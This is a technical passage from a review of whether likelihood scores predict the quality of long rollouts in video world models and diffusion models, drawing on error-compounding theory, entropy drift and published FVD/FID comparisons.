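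The same multiplication applies whenever there is one right answer at each step. Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, train networks on repeating strings of letters and test them both with true histories and on their own output. If $\epsilon_j$ is the chance of a mistake at step $j$ when everything before it was right, then

$$\Pr(\text{no mistakes in } k \text{ steps})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-\epsilon_j)$$

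They use this identity to explain why a network can have high one-step accuracy and still reproduce long strings badly. The identity is less useful for video, because many next frames are acceptable and someone has to decide what counts as a mistake.

### How small the excess loss must be

Likelihood does constrain rollouts if the excess loss on the whole clip is small enough. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds it:

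$$\mathrm{TV}(P,M)=\max_A |P(A)-M(A)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)}$$

with the KL divergence in nats. The event $A$ can be anything one could check on a finished clip, such as a ball vanishing or a gripper ending up with a cup in it. If the total variation is 0.1, the model's rollouts show each such event with a frequency within ten percentage points of the true one. The average of any coherence score between 0 and 1 is also within 0.1 of its average on real clips. That is a remarkably broad guarantee from a single number, and it includes scores nobody has thought of yet.

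It is also expensive. A total variation of 0.1 requires

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)\le 2\times 0.1^2 = 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

for the whole clip, or 0.029 bits. On the 15-frame clips of 64 × 64 video this is less than two ten-millionths of a bit per dimension. One can't blame a loose inequality, either. For the model with the 1% chance of breaking, the excess over 100 frames is 1.005 nats, which gives a bound of 0.71, while the true distance is 0.63.

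The guarantee covers only actions chosen as they were in the recordings, so it doesn't apply when a planner tries movements the robot never made. Diffusion models introduce further errors. *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (2025), which also uses KL divergences, includes a term for the error from starting each block of frames from pure noise instead of heavily noised video. This term shrinks exponentially as the noising process gets longer.

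Researchers cannot measure the excess loss on natural video because its entropy is unknown. They can calculate the lowest possible loss on Moving MNIST, a set of artificial clips in which two handwritten digits drift about, cross each other and bounce off the edges, because the digits move deterministically. Weissenborn and colleagues say their best model "virtually solves the task". It scored 86.2 nats per frame when predicting ten frames after ten true ones, against a lower bound of 85.1.

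Its excess is 1.1 nats per frame, or 11 nats over the ten frames. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{11/2}\approx 2.35$$

which is no guarantee, since total variation can never exceed 1. The Jensen floor is hardly better: it promises that at least one rollout in 60,000 is possible.

Even this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The loss treats a grey value of 0.3 as a 30% chance of white, so the 85.1 nats come from grey pixels in the digits, not from uncertainty about where the digits will move. The excess over this bound is therefore a proxy for the KL divergence between distributions of clips. The bound is also disputed. Kalchbrenner and colleagues, whose earlier test Weissenborn and colleagues copied, had put it at 86.3, which would place the new model's loss slightly below the theoretical minimum. The two estimates differ by 1.2 nats per frame,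 whereas a total variation of 0.1 over ten frames would require an excess of at most 0.002 nats per frame.

Rollouts can be good even when the guarantee is empty, because total variation counts every difference that a statistical test could detect. In the ball example, the model with slightly too much sensor noise is at a distance of almost 1 from real footage, since a test on all the colour values of a clip would easily find the extra noise. People care about coarser features, such as where the objects are. The KL divergence for the objects' positions cannot exceed the divergence for the whole clip and may be far smaller, but a likelihood in pixels does not show how much of the divergence comes from the positions.

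### Guarantees from training data

Because the entropy is unknown, we can't directly measure how much a model's loss exceeds it. Learning theory can instead bound how far a model is from the truth if it has the best likelihood on enough training clips.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) answer this question for imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Earlier theory had suggested that copying errors could grow with the square of the horizon. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that a generative sequence model is a special case of imitation learning, with the next item as the "action" and everything before it as the "state". For a world model, the next frame takes the place of the expert's action, and the opening frames and the robot's commands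 are given.

The results use the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Its square is

$$D_H^2(P,M)=\int\big(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{M}\big)^2$$

and total variation is never larger than $D_H$. Suppose that a developer picks, from a finite set of $N$ possible models, the one with the highest likelihood on $n$ independent clips, and that the true distribution is itself in the set. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

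$$D_H^2(P,M)\le\frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in the theorem's bound because maximising the sum of one-step log-likelihoods is the same as maximising the likelihood of whole trajectories, so the bound already covers the error on the whole clip. This is consistent with the 1% example. If $D_H^2$ is 0.01 over 100 frames, the model can break at most about 1% of its rollouts, which means a chance of roughly 0.01% per frame. For the same $D_H^2$, a longer clip requires a lower error rate per frame.

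Foster and colleagues also show why errors need not compound when the expert is deterministic. The copy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whether one follows the expert or the copy. What happens after the first disagreement doesn't affect that chance. If quality is a total score between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most $4R\,D_H^2$. In a random world, the guarantee is weaker, and the error generally falls as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$.

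For video, the cap on the score is harmless, because a rollout can be scored by the fraction of its frames that look right. Video models usually use the same weights at every frame, which keeps the number of possible models from growing with the horizon, but that number is already enormous. The large model of Weissenborn and colleagues has 373 million parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, $\log N$ is about 8.3 billion, and the theorem requires about 1.7 trillion clips to bring $D_H$ down to 0.1. The robot dataset they trained on has about 40,000 clips. Counting parameters this way is very pessimistic, and finer counts exist, but the theorem should not be read as a guarantee for a network of this size.

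The assumption that fails is that the model can represent the true distribution. No video network can represent the physics, the lighting and the camera exactly, and some can't represent simpler things. For example, the smaller-context models of Weissenborn and colleagues take only a few previous frames as input, so once the arm has hidden a ball for longer than that, they have no information about what the ball looked like.

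### When no available model is right

Rohatgi and colleagues study this case, and horizon comes back. They construct a set of models in which the best one is within a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ of the truth, but the model with the highest likelihood has a squared distance of at least the order of

$$\min(1,\;\varepsilon^2 H)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. Constants aside, a best available squared distance of 0.0001 can turn into 0.01 at 100 steps and into complete failure at 10,000. More data does not help. The better model is in the set and likelihood passes it over.

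They also prove an upper limit on the damage. It assumes that no candidate underrates any possible next item by more than a factor of $W$. With unlimited data, the squared distance of the chosen model is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{H\log W}{\delta}\,\varepsilon^2$$

except with probability $\delta$. For token models $W$ is finite, if large. A continuous model such as a flow may have no such $W$ at all, because its density can be almost zero where real frames lie, and without a limit they give examples where likelihood picks a useless model even though a good one exists. For pixels the limit does little good in any case. If no colour value's probability is too low by more than a factor of 2, $H\log W$ for a 15-frame clip is about 128,000. Unless $\varepsilon^2$ is tiny, the result exceeds the largest possible distance.

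Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that sums separate losses for separate steps can multiply the squared error by a factor proportional to $H$. Their construction gives every step its own parameters, which video networks do not do, and the best model's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$. At 100 steps, a hundred times $2^{-100}$ is still negligible. The theorem establishes how large the error can be relative to the best model's, so it does not prove that step-by-step training must fail on real video.

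A different estimator compares the probabilities that pairs of models assign to whole trajectories, and it keeps the error within a constant factor of the best available. But for each candidate model, it must search over all the others, and Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical for large models. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can do nearly as well for a simple family of sequence models. The data contain enough information to choose a model with good rollouts, but finding that model may take too much computation.

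### Models that cannot correct themselves

Rohatgi and colleagues' examples are abstract. Two small video games show the same failure on screen, and both come from one researcher.

In *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, Talvitie built a game called Mini-Golf, whose frames are black-and-white images of 20 × 3 pixels. A ball knocks down a wall, bounces back, and then falls into a pit unless a sliding cover is in the right place. The model predicts each pixel from a small window around it in the last two frames. A window nine pixels wide is enough for perfect prediction. With a width of seven, the window around a pixel next to the ball doesn't show whether the ball is about to bounce off a wall, so the model assigns some probability to both outcomes.

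In a rollout, a stray black pixel soon appears beside the ball. No real frame contains such a pixel, so the training data did not determine what the model should predict next. More stray pixels follow, and before long the ball is unrecognizable. A planner that ran 50 of these rollouts of up to 80 steps for each possible action did no better than one that chose actions at random.

To fix this, Talvitie trained the model on some of its own mistakes, replacing real frames in the input with frames the model had sampled and keeping the real next frame as the target. The model still produced stray pixels but learned to turn them white again. Three versions of this training all led to nearly perfect planning, but the resulting models' log-likelihoods on real histories were no better than those of the ordinary models, and one was much worse.

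With the nine-pixel window, where a perfect model was available, ordinary training worked well and the new method only slowed learning. This fits the theory in Foster et al. and Rohatgi et al. However, the game is tiny and deterministic, and limiting the model to a seven-pixel window is a very specific kind of misspecification.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives a starker example. In a game called Shooter, targets have bullseyes that slide back and forth. A model given only the current image cannot determine which way a bullseye is moving, though it can predict everything else perfectly. The model with the lowest possible one-step error gets the bullseyes wrong and produces an odd image. When that image is fed back as input, the model within a few steps assigns a low probability to whole targets surviving. Another model in the same family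 makes identical one-step errors on real images but still predicts sensibly after an odd one, so its rollouts remain useful.

Talvitie's main theorem compares three ways of bounding the error in a model's forecast of total reward. The tightest bound uses the difference between the model's distribution of states and the true one several steps ahead. The second uses a self-correction error, the chance that the model misses the true next state when its input is its own sample. The ordinary one-step error gives the loosest bound, because that bound counts every prediction after the first wrong state as wrong.

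The theorem requires a deterministic environment and a "blind" policy, one whose actions don't depend on the state. A replayed action sequence is blind, but a robot policy that reacts to generated frames is not. Real video often comes from environments that aren't deterministic. Talvitie uses a coin toss to show the problem this causes. If a perfect model samples tails when the recording has heads, it is penalized for continuing with tails. Training a world model to steer its samples back to the recording can therefore teach it to ignore real randomness, such as which exit the agent takes in Teleport.

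### Growth by a fixed factor

The usual picture of error accumulation is geometric. Take a system with a single number as its state, such as the angle of a pole, and suppose each step multiplies it by $\lambda$ and adds a random push:

$$x_{t+1}=\lambda x_t+\text{noise}$$

A model has everything right except that it adds a small constant $b$ at every step. Its average error $e_t$ then follows $e_{t+1}=\lambda e_t+b$. Starting from zero, after $T$ steps it is

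$$e_T=b\,\frac{\lambda^T-1}{\lambda-1}$$

or simply $bT$ when $\lambda=1$.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.9$, a system that settles down | 6.5$b$ | 9.9$b$ | 10$b$ |
| $\lambda=1$ | 10$b$ | 50$b$ | 100$b$ |
| $\lambda=1.1$, a pole tipping over | 16$b$ | 1,164$b$ | 137,796$b$ |

If the pushes are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the excess loss is $b^2/2\sigma^2$ nats per step in all three rows, regardless of $\lambda$. With $b=0.1\sigma$, this is 0.005 nats per step, or 0.5 nats over 100 steps.

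By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of half a nat keeps the total variation to at most 0.5, even for the tipping pole, whose forecast is off by nearly 14,000$\sigma$. This is possible because the instability that magnifies the model's error also magnifies the random pushes, and after 100 steps the true states have a spread of about 30,000$\sigma$. The forecast is far from any recording but describes the range of possible futures fairly well. Geometric error growth is therefore worst for scores like PSNR that compare a rollout with one recording, and it matters less for coherence if the world is just as unstable as the model. In a world with very little noise, the same bias would be a serious fault, but it would also reduce likelihood far more, because $\sigma$ is in the denominator.

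Papers on world models prove versions of the same formula with an upper bound instead of an equality. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) considers a model that predicts an internal code for the next state, and assumes that its one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ for every code and every action. If one step multiplies the distance between two codes by at most $L$, the rollout error stays bounded for $L<1$, grows at most linearly for $L=1$, and has a geometrically growing bound for $L>1$. The assumption is weak because it includes codes that no real observation would produce, which a held-out test never covers.

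*Cycle-World* (2026) has a similar upper bound for a video model trained with a reverse-prediction check on its output. It argues that the check reduces drift because the bound is lower with the check than without it. But each model's actual error can lie anywhere below its bound, so evidence that the check reduces drift has to come from experiments.

A single growth factor also describes many scenes poorly. A ball rolling on a table barely magnifies a small error, but when a gripper closes, a millimetre's difference determines whether it holds the cup. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such sharp discontinuities, along with branching futures and things the camera cannot see, among the reasons long rollouts are brittle. According to the paper, several remedies help but none removes the problem. Researchers should measure how fast errors grow in a given model, as they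 have done for robots.

### Entropy drift

One way to test a model's rollouts is to generate a long sequence, use the model's own probabilities to measure its uncertainty at each step, and compare the average with its average loss on real data. In a perfect model the two averages match. If the uncertainty rises as the rollout gets longer, the model is generating histories that make its next-step predictions less and less certain.

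Braverman and colleagues ran this test on language models and found large drifts, measured in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on text it had written itself. Two other models make a better comparison because they were trained on the same collection of news text. Their perplexities were 29.8 and 28.1 on real text but 49.4 and 34.7 on their own text, so comparing them by likelihood on real text would have missed most of the difference.

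Their theorem shows that such drift is compatible with a very good likelihood. If the average excess loss is $\varepsilon$ nats per word over $T$ words, the gap between the model's loss on real text and its uncertainty on its own is at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log V+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches about $1/T$, the bound is larger than any gap that could occur. The proof first mixes in a small share of uniformly random text, so that no sequence has a probability near zero. Video models that predict tokens also have a finite vocabulary, so the theorem carries over to them. It does not carry over directly to flows and diffusion models, whose densities have no such limit.

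Larger models drift less, but on prose the improvement is small. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested models from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and computer code. On the articles and stories, drift shrank with roughly the $-0.05$ power of model size, so a model ten times larger drifted only about 11% less. On code the power was about $-0.3$, which halves the drift for each tenfold increase in size. Likelihood improves steadily with size, so on prose the two measures diverge further as models grow.

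Their explanation is a version of the 1% example in which the data set the chance of breaking. Suppose a model derails for good whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the chance of this at each step falls with the amount of training data $m$ as

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

In prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1 because more text always brings more rare words, so the chance hardly falls. In the code that Cao and colleagues tested, $\alpha$ is about 1.5. Their model assumes that tokens are independent and that recovery is impossible. Neither is true of language or video, but the model's predictions came fairly close to the measured rates. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are not many. Video also has plenty of rare events, but these experiments don't show whether video tokens behave more like prose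 or code.

The usual remedies, lowering the sampling temperature or excluding improbable tokens, make samples steadier by reducing uncertainty, but they also lower the likelihood of real text. Cao and colleagues found the same for instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and in the largest models the uncertainty ended up too low. Too much uncertainty makes text incoherent, and too little makes it repetitive. In video, the equivalents are presumably exploding colours and frozen motion, both of which Weissenborn and colleagues saw in their samples.

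However, improving long rollouts does not have to reduce one-step likelihood. Braverman and colleagues adjusted each next-word probability according to how uncertain the model would be one step later, and fitted the strength of the adjustment to real text. In theory this cannot worsen the likelihood, and in their experiment it lowered the perplexity of one model's long generations by almost 20 points. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can match its uncertainty to its loss without losing likelihood if another model can predict how uncertain each possible continuation will be, though they describe their own procedure as impractical.

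## Published comparisons: video models scored on both measures

In theory, the gap between likelihood and rollout quality can be wide, but the theory doesn't predict how wide it is in the models people train. Few papers report both measures for the same video models, and most of those date from 2019 and 2020.

### Two orders of generating a clip

Weissenborn and colleagues trained networks on two datasets to generate 64 × 64 video one colour value at a time. BAIR Robot Pushing has about 40,000 training clips of a robot arm pushing objects around a box. Kinetics-600 has roughly 400,000 YouTube clips of 600 kinds of human action, with moving cameras and occasional scene cuts. Apart from size, the models differ mainly in the order in which they generate pixels.

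The single-frame model finishes one frame before it starts the next. It generates each frame row by row from the top left (raster-scan order), and the only earlier frames it uses as context are the last three. The spatiotemporal model splits a 16-frame clip into 16 interleaved slices. The first slice holds every second pixel, in each direction, of frames 0, 4, 8 and 12. The next three slices complete those four frames, and the other twelve fill in the remaining frames. The model therefore has a rough version of frame 12 before it generates any of frame 1. A third model, called spatial, interleaves pixels in the same way, but only within blocks of four consecutive frames.

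By the chain rule, any order is a legitimate way to multiply out the probability of a clip, so perfect models would tie. The trained ones did not. These are the results on Kinetics, where lower is better in every column:

| Model | Bits per dimension | FVD, first 16 frames | FVD, average over a longer rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame, large | 1.14 | 207 | 353 |
| Spatiotemporal, large | 1.19 | 170 | 316 |
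| Single-frame, small | 1.40 | 243 | 413 |
| Spatial, small | 1.47 | 263 | 450 |
| Spatiotemporal, small | 1.49 | 195 | 375 |

The large single-frame model has the better likelihood by 0.05 bits per dimension, or about 9,200 bits over the 15 predicted frames. But its FVD is 37 points worse, while repeated measurements vary by only 5 to 8 points. Many of its samples show what Weissenborn and colleagues call colour "explosions", in which strange colours spread across the picture.

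They attribute the explosions to the raster-scan order. The spatiotemporal model predicts pixels from the whole length of the clip early on, and these anchor everything it generates later. This fits the theory of error accumulation, because in the first slice frame 12 comes three frames after frame 0 instead of twelve, so mistakes have fewer chances to build up. A likelihood score doesn't reflect this advantage, because during scoring the single-frame model always has three true frames to work from.

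The models differ in memory as well as order. The spatiotemporal model can use information from up to 16 frames, and the other two from only four. The small spatial model, which is also limited to four frames, has the worst FVD of the five. The longer memory might therefore explain some or all of the difference, and the published results can't separate its effect from that of order.

Spearman's rank correlation gives a rough summary of how well the measures agree. If $d$ is the difference between a model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other, then for $n$ models

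$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the five Kinetics models, $\sum d^2 = 16$ and $\rho = 0.2$. Put another way, bits per dimension picks the model with the better FVD in six of the ten possible pairs, where coin tossing would manage five. With the longer-rollout FVD, the correlation rises to 0.6. The single-frame models do relatively better there, which is odd if their main problem is that errors accumulate.

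On BAIR, the agreement is perfect:

| Model | Bits per dimension | FVD, first 16 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Spatiotemporal, large | 1.35 | 94 ± 2 |
| Single-frame, small | 1.49 | 104 ± 4 |
| Spatiotemporal, small | 1.53 | 106 ± 3 |
| Spatial, small | 1.57 | 111 ± 4 |

The large model is clearly best on both measures. The order of the three small models is much less certain, since their FVD scores differ by about the size of the error bars. All four FVD scores are also near the score between two samples of real BAIR video, which limits how well FVD can distinguish the models.

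The ranking that both measures produce is also not obviously the right one. When the arm hid an object for a while, the models without temporal interleaving lost track of it. In one rollout, a green ball reappeared deformed and a second green ball appeared at the edge of the picture. The small spatiotemporal model kept the objects in place, though it also deformed the ball. Yet the small single-frame model scores better than it on both bits per dimension and FVD. Weissenborn and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the dataset, in which long occlusions presumably matter too little to affect an average score.

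### The same orders on tokens

Rakhimov and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later, with models that predict tokens instead of pixels. They had to write the network from scratch because the original code was not public. With four codes at each position, they obtained:

| Generation order | BAIR, bits per code | BAIR, FVD | Kinetics, bits per code | Kinetics, FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 1.53 | 126 | 2.14 | 225 |
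| Spatiotemporal | 1.62 | 146 | 2.47 | 338 |
| Spatial | 2.99 | 920 | 4.22 | 2,845 |

The two measures agree completely on both datasets, and the single-frame order scores best. This is evidence against the idea that raster-scan order makes video unstable in general. Perhaps errors in tokens do less damage because the decoder can only turn them into the kinds of image patch it has learned. The attention layers also cover the whole input instead of small blocks, so this is not a clean replication.

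With one code per position, likelihood and FVD rank the top two models on BAIR differently. The model with the spatiotemporal order has the better likelihood (1.25 bits against 1.28) but the worse FVD (276 against 259). The likelihood difference is only 0.03 bits, so the reversal is weak evidence that the two measures conflict.

On Kinetics, a baseline that repeats the last real frame has an FVD of 271, which is better than the spatiotemporal model's score. Rakhimov and colleagues report that about half the clips from their model had artifacts. The two measures agree largely because one model did badly on both, and agreement is easiest to get in that case.

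### VideoFlow and its rivals

Kumar, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *VideoFlow*, applied a normalising flow to the same BAIR footage without using the recorded robot actions. Their model predicts each frame from the previous three, and it scored 1.87 bits per pixel on held-out clips. Two variational autoencoders, SAVP-VAE and SV2P, give only upper bounds on their NLL, of 6.73 and 6.78 bits per pixel.

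The margin looks very large. Kumar and colleagues give the unit as bits per pixel, but Weissenborn and colleagues list the same 1.87 as bits per dimension, a scale on which random guessing scores 8. On that scale, the bounds for the two rival models are not much better than guessing, yet both models produce recognisable videos of a robot arm.

Kumar and colleagues explain that the rival models have poor likelihoods because they were not trained on the likelihood bound. Their objective weights one term of the bound differently, and they sometimes receive their own predictions instead of real frames during training. Their developers also tune the amount of pixel noise by hand and leave it out when generating. Such a model can put the arm in a sensible place and still assign a very low probability to the exact colour values of a real frame. The reported NLLs are upper bounds, so the true values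 may be lower.

FVD gives a different picture. Kumar and colleagues measured it for several clip lengths and two temperatures:

| Clip length and given frames | VideoFlow, temperature 1.0 | VideoFlow, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 frames, 3 given | 149 | 95 |
| 16 frames, 3 given | 221 | 127 |
| 16 frames, 2 given | 251 | 131 |

With 16 frames and two given, earlier work had reported FVDs of 263 for SV2P and a better 116 for SAVP. SAVP differs from SAVP-VAE in adding adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated videos from real ones. SAVP has no likelihood bound and SAVP-VAE has no FVD, so SV2P is the only competitor with both.

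At a temperature of 1.0, which gives the distribution used to compute the 1.87 bits per dimension, VideoFlow's FVD is 251 against SV2P's 263, a lead of only 12 points despite its lead of nearly 5 bits per dimension. At 0.8, VideoFlow's FVD is close to SAVP's. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of these FVD comparisons is direct, because the other models trained on 16 frames with two given, while VideoFlow trained on 13 with three given. Weissenborn and colleagues give a similar warning about their own comparison with VideoFlow, because their models start from a single real frame.

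VideoFlow, the model trained for likelihood, had clearly better rollouts on a simpler dataset, in which a coloured shape moves in one of eight random directions at a constant speed. It reached 0.04 bits per pixel, and raters mistook its videos for real ones 31.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for SAVP-VAE and 17.5% for SV2P.

The moving shape is also a rare case where we can calculate the minimum loss. Once the model has one frame, only the direction is uncertain, and specifying one of eight directions takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. VideoFlow's 0.04 bits per pixel comes to about 164 bits per frame, or about 160 more than the minimum. That excess is far too large for any theoretical guarantee to apply, yet the shapes VideoFlow generates consistently set off in one of the eight permitted directions.

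### What the temperature changes

Lowering VideoFlow's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 reduces its FVD from 221 to 127 on 16-frame clips with three given frames. The weights don't change, so neither does the reported likelihood. A reader who saw only the two FVD scores might think the second came from a much better model.

In VideoFlow, the temperature $T$ multiplies the predicted standard deviation before each draw. Temperature usually means raising probabilities to the power $1/\tau$, which multiplies the variance of a Gaussian by $\tau$. So $\tau = T^2$, and VideoFlow's 0.8 corresponds to 0.64 on the usual scale, a much stronger adjustment than the 0.9 that Weissenborn and colleagues chose.

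One can estimate what the adjustment would do to the likelihood if anybody reported it for the distribution that generates the videos. Suppose the predicted spreads are correct on average. The formula for the excess loss of a forecast with the wrong spread, with $r = 0.8$, gives

$$\log_2 0.8+\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{0.8^2}-1\right)\approx 0.08 \text{ bits per dimension}$$

VideoFlow would score about 1.95 instead of 1.87, although the distribution with the worse score produces better videos. The difference is about 15,000 bits over 15 frames, which is more than the difference between the two large models of Weissenborn and colleagues on Kinetics.

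The improvement comes with a loss of variety. At lower temperatures, Kumar and colleagues saw the background objects stay still and clear while the arm moved less randomly. At higher temperatures, the arm moved more freely and the background grew noisy. The videos fooled raters most often at 0.6, the lower of the two temperatures tested. But lowering the temperature made results worse for two competing models, SV2P and SAVP-VAE. These models already leave out pixel noise, so a lower temperature may have removed only useful variety.

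Temperature also decides whether the measures agree on BAIR. Weissenborn and colleagues give the longer-rollout FVD of their three small models at both settings:

| Small model | Bits per dimension | FVD at temperature 1.0 | FVD at temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 1.49 | 153 ± 7 | 99 ± 2 |
| Spatiotemporal | 1.53 | 122 ± 4 | 106 ± 2 |
| Spatial | 1.57 | 134 ± 4 | 108 ± 1 |

The model with the best likelihood has the worst FVD at 1.0 and the best at 0.9. The perfect rank agreement on BAIR therefore exists only after the adjustment. With unadjusted samples, the rank correlation for these three models is −0.5. The 0.9 setting was chosen because it gave better results on validation clips. That is a reasonable way to get good videos, but it makes the table a poor test of whether likelihood predicts sample quality.

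The single-frame model gains the most from a lower sampling temperature, improving by 54 points compared with 16 for the spatiotemporal model. This suggests that its one-step predictions were good overall, but a small share of bad samples did a lot of damage over a rollout, and a slightly lower temperature removed most of them. On Kinetics, lowering the temperature to 0.9 was not enough to stop the explosions.

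### Likelihood against FID in diffusion models

Since 2020, most papers that report both measures have been about still images, and most have been about diffusion models. They don't measure errors that grow over time, but they cover many more models than the video papers do.

Shen and colleagues collected published results on CIFAR-10 alongside their own. Twelve of the entries have both an NLL and an FID, and the rank correlation between the two is about −0.65, so better likelihood tends to go with worse images in this table. At one end, MuLAN has 2.55 bits per dimension and an FID of 17.62, and at the other, a version of ScoreODE has 3.44 bits and an FID of 2.37. The correlation isn't evidence that one causes the other, because the entries come from different laboratories, which computed likelihoods in different ways, and developers who aim for one measure tend to neglect the other.

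Two entries avoid most of these problems because they are the same model, W-PCDM, trained for the same number of steps with two weightings of the loss. With a weighting meant for likelihood, it scored 2.35 bits per dimension and an FID of 6.23. With one meant for image quality, it scored 10.31 bits and an FID of 2.42. Random guessing would score 8, so by this figure a generator of good pictures predicts test images worse than noise does. (The 10.31 may be well above the true NLL if it is a bound, as likelihoods for this kind of model usually are.)

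The conflict is milder in Shen and colleagues' own experiments. They add a little noise to the images in both training and testing, and adding more improved the likelihood but made FID slightly worse. They explain that the noise hides small fluctuations in pixel values, which makes the density easier to learn. Since they were aiming for record likelihoods, they left sample quality to future work.

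The merged diffusion models of Esfandiari and colleagues show how loosely the measures are tied. The earlier the generator switches from the image-quality model to the likelihood model, the more of the work the likelihood model does. On CIFAR-10:

| Share of the schedule given to the likelihood model | NLL (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 0.3 | 2.63 | 2.01 |
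| 0.5 | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| 0.7 | 2.63 | 6.86 |
| All | 2.64 | 9.37 |

Likelihood improves in the top half of the table while FID barely changes, and FID more than triples in the bottom half with little change in likelihood. You can infer almost nothing about one measure from the other, even though every row is built from the same two networks. On slightly more varied 32 × 32 images from ImageNet, a merged model matched the likelihood model's 3.72 bits and had an FID of 6.58, better than either of its two parts (7.38 and 9.85).

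*When Are Two Scores Better Than One* (2026), which studies groups of diffusion models that pool their predictions, reports that the training loss did not reliably predict FID. The researchers tracked both measures during training, and also as they added noise to the model's denoising estimates, and found no reliable relationship in either case.

### Larger models improve on both

The best evidence in favour of likelihood comes from making a model bigger while keeping its design. On Kinetics, the small models of Weissenborn and colleagues have 46 million parameters and the large ones 373 million. Going from small to large improved the single-frame model from 1.40 to 1.14 bits per dimension and from 243 to 207 in FVD, and the spatiotemporal model from 1.49 to 1.19 bits and from 195 to 170. The large models also trained for more steps, but that shouldn't matter here, because a developer who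 trains a model for longer also wants to know whether better likelihood comes with better rollouts.

Changing the order from single-frame to spatiotemporal lowers FVD more than an eightfold increase in size does. The drop is 48 points for the small models and 37 for the large ones, while likelihood gets slightly worse at both sizes. A developer who watched only likelihood would keep scaling up the single-frame design and see the videos improve, without learning that changing the order takes less compute and would have improved them more.

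In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained world models of many sizes on tokens, mainly from 8.6 years of recorded human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat video game. No model trained on the same data twice, so overfitting was not an issue and the training loss could stand in for the held-out loss. They compared the loss of various checkpoints (states of a model saved during training) with the quality of the videos each one generated. The correlation was 0.77 for LPIPS and 0.83 for FVD, with two early checkpoints as outliers.

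This strongly supports using loss within one family of models. Pearce and colleagues suggest that loss tracks performance because, to keep lowering its loss, a world model must first capture basic shapes and colours, then textures and physics, then rare interactions between objects, and eventually the behaviour of other players. They argue that earlier imitation-learning studies reported a weak link between loss and performance because their models overfit small datasets.

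A correlation of 0.83 still leaves about 30% of the variation in FVD unexplained. More importantly, it covers checkpoints with a wide range of losses, including some from early in training, and nobody needs a subtle measure to see that a barely trained model is worse. Developers usually have to choose between models with similar losses. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and the new set of models has a spread of losses only $u$ times as wide, the correlation $r$ falls to

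$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of $r = 0.83$ falls to 0.35 when the spread in loss is a quarter of the original. Loss would still be useful for deciding whether to continue a training run, but rather weak for choosing between two final candidates.

The agreement also depends on keeping the tokeniser fixed. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) compared image generators built on different tokenisers and found only a moderate or weak correlation between diffusion loss and sample quality. The tokenisers that reproduced images most accurately tended to give worse generators. A different score, which measures how real images halfway between neighbouring codes look, had a correlation close to 0.9 with sample quality. So a developer can use loss to compare sizes of one model, but needs another measure to choose the tokeniser.

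Another scaling study, *GAIA-1* (2023), describes a world model for self-driving cars. Its developers fitted a power law to models with between 0.65 million and 650 million parameters and used it to predict the final model's loss on driving footage from areas excluded from training. The prediction was highly accurate, and the models used to make it took less than a twentieth of the final model's compute. The scaling analysis includes no measure of video quality, so it shows that likelihood is predictable but not whether the rollouts improved at the same rate.

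### How likelihood dropped out of the results tables

By 2020, different groups of researchers had started to use different measures. When Rakhimov and colleagues compared eleven methods on BAIR, only three had entries for both bits per dimension and FVD, and two of those were versions of their own model. On Kinetics, the best FVD in their comparison was 26, from an adversarial network, while the large spatiotemporal model of Weissenborn and colleagues scored 170. Adversarial networks have no computable likelihood, so a ranking by likelihood would have left out the best generators by FVD.

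Diffusion models then took over. Computing their likelihood accurately for video takes a lot of compute, and their developers mostly compete on how the videos look. In late 2025, Gu and colleagues described the leading video generators as almost exclusively diffusion models, and knew of only one earlier video model based on a normalising flow, VideoFlow. Their own flow can compute a likelihood directly, but they compared it with other generators using VBench, a collection of automatic scores for things like picture quality and whether the right objects appear.

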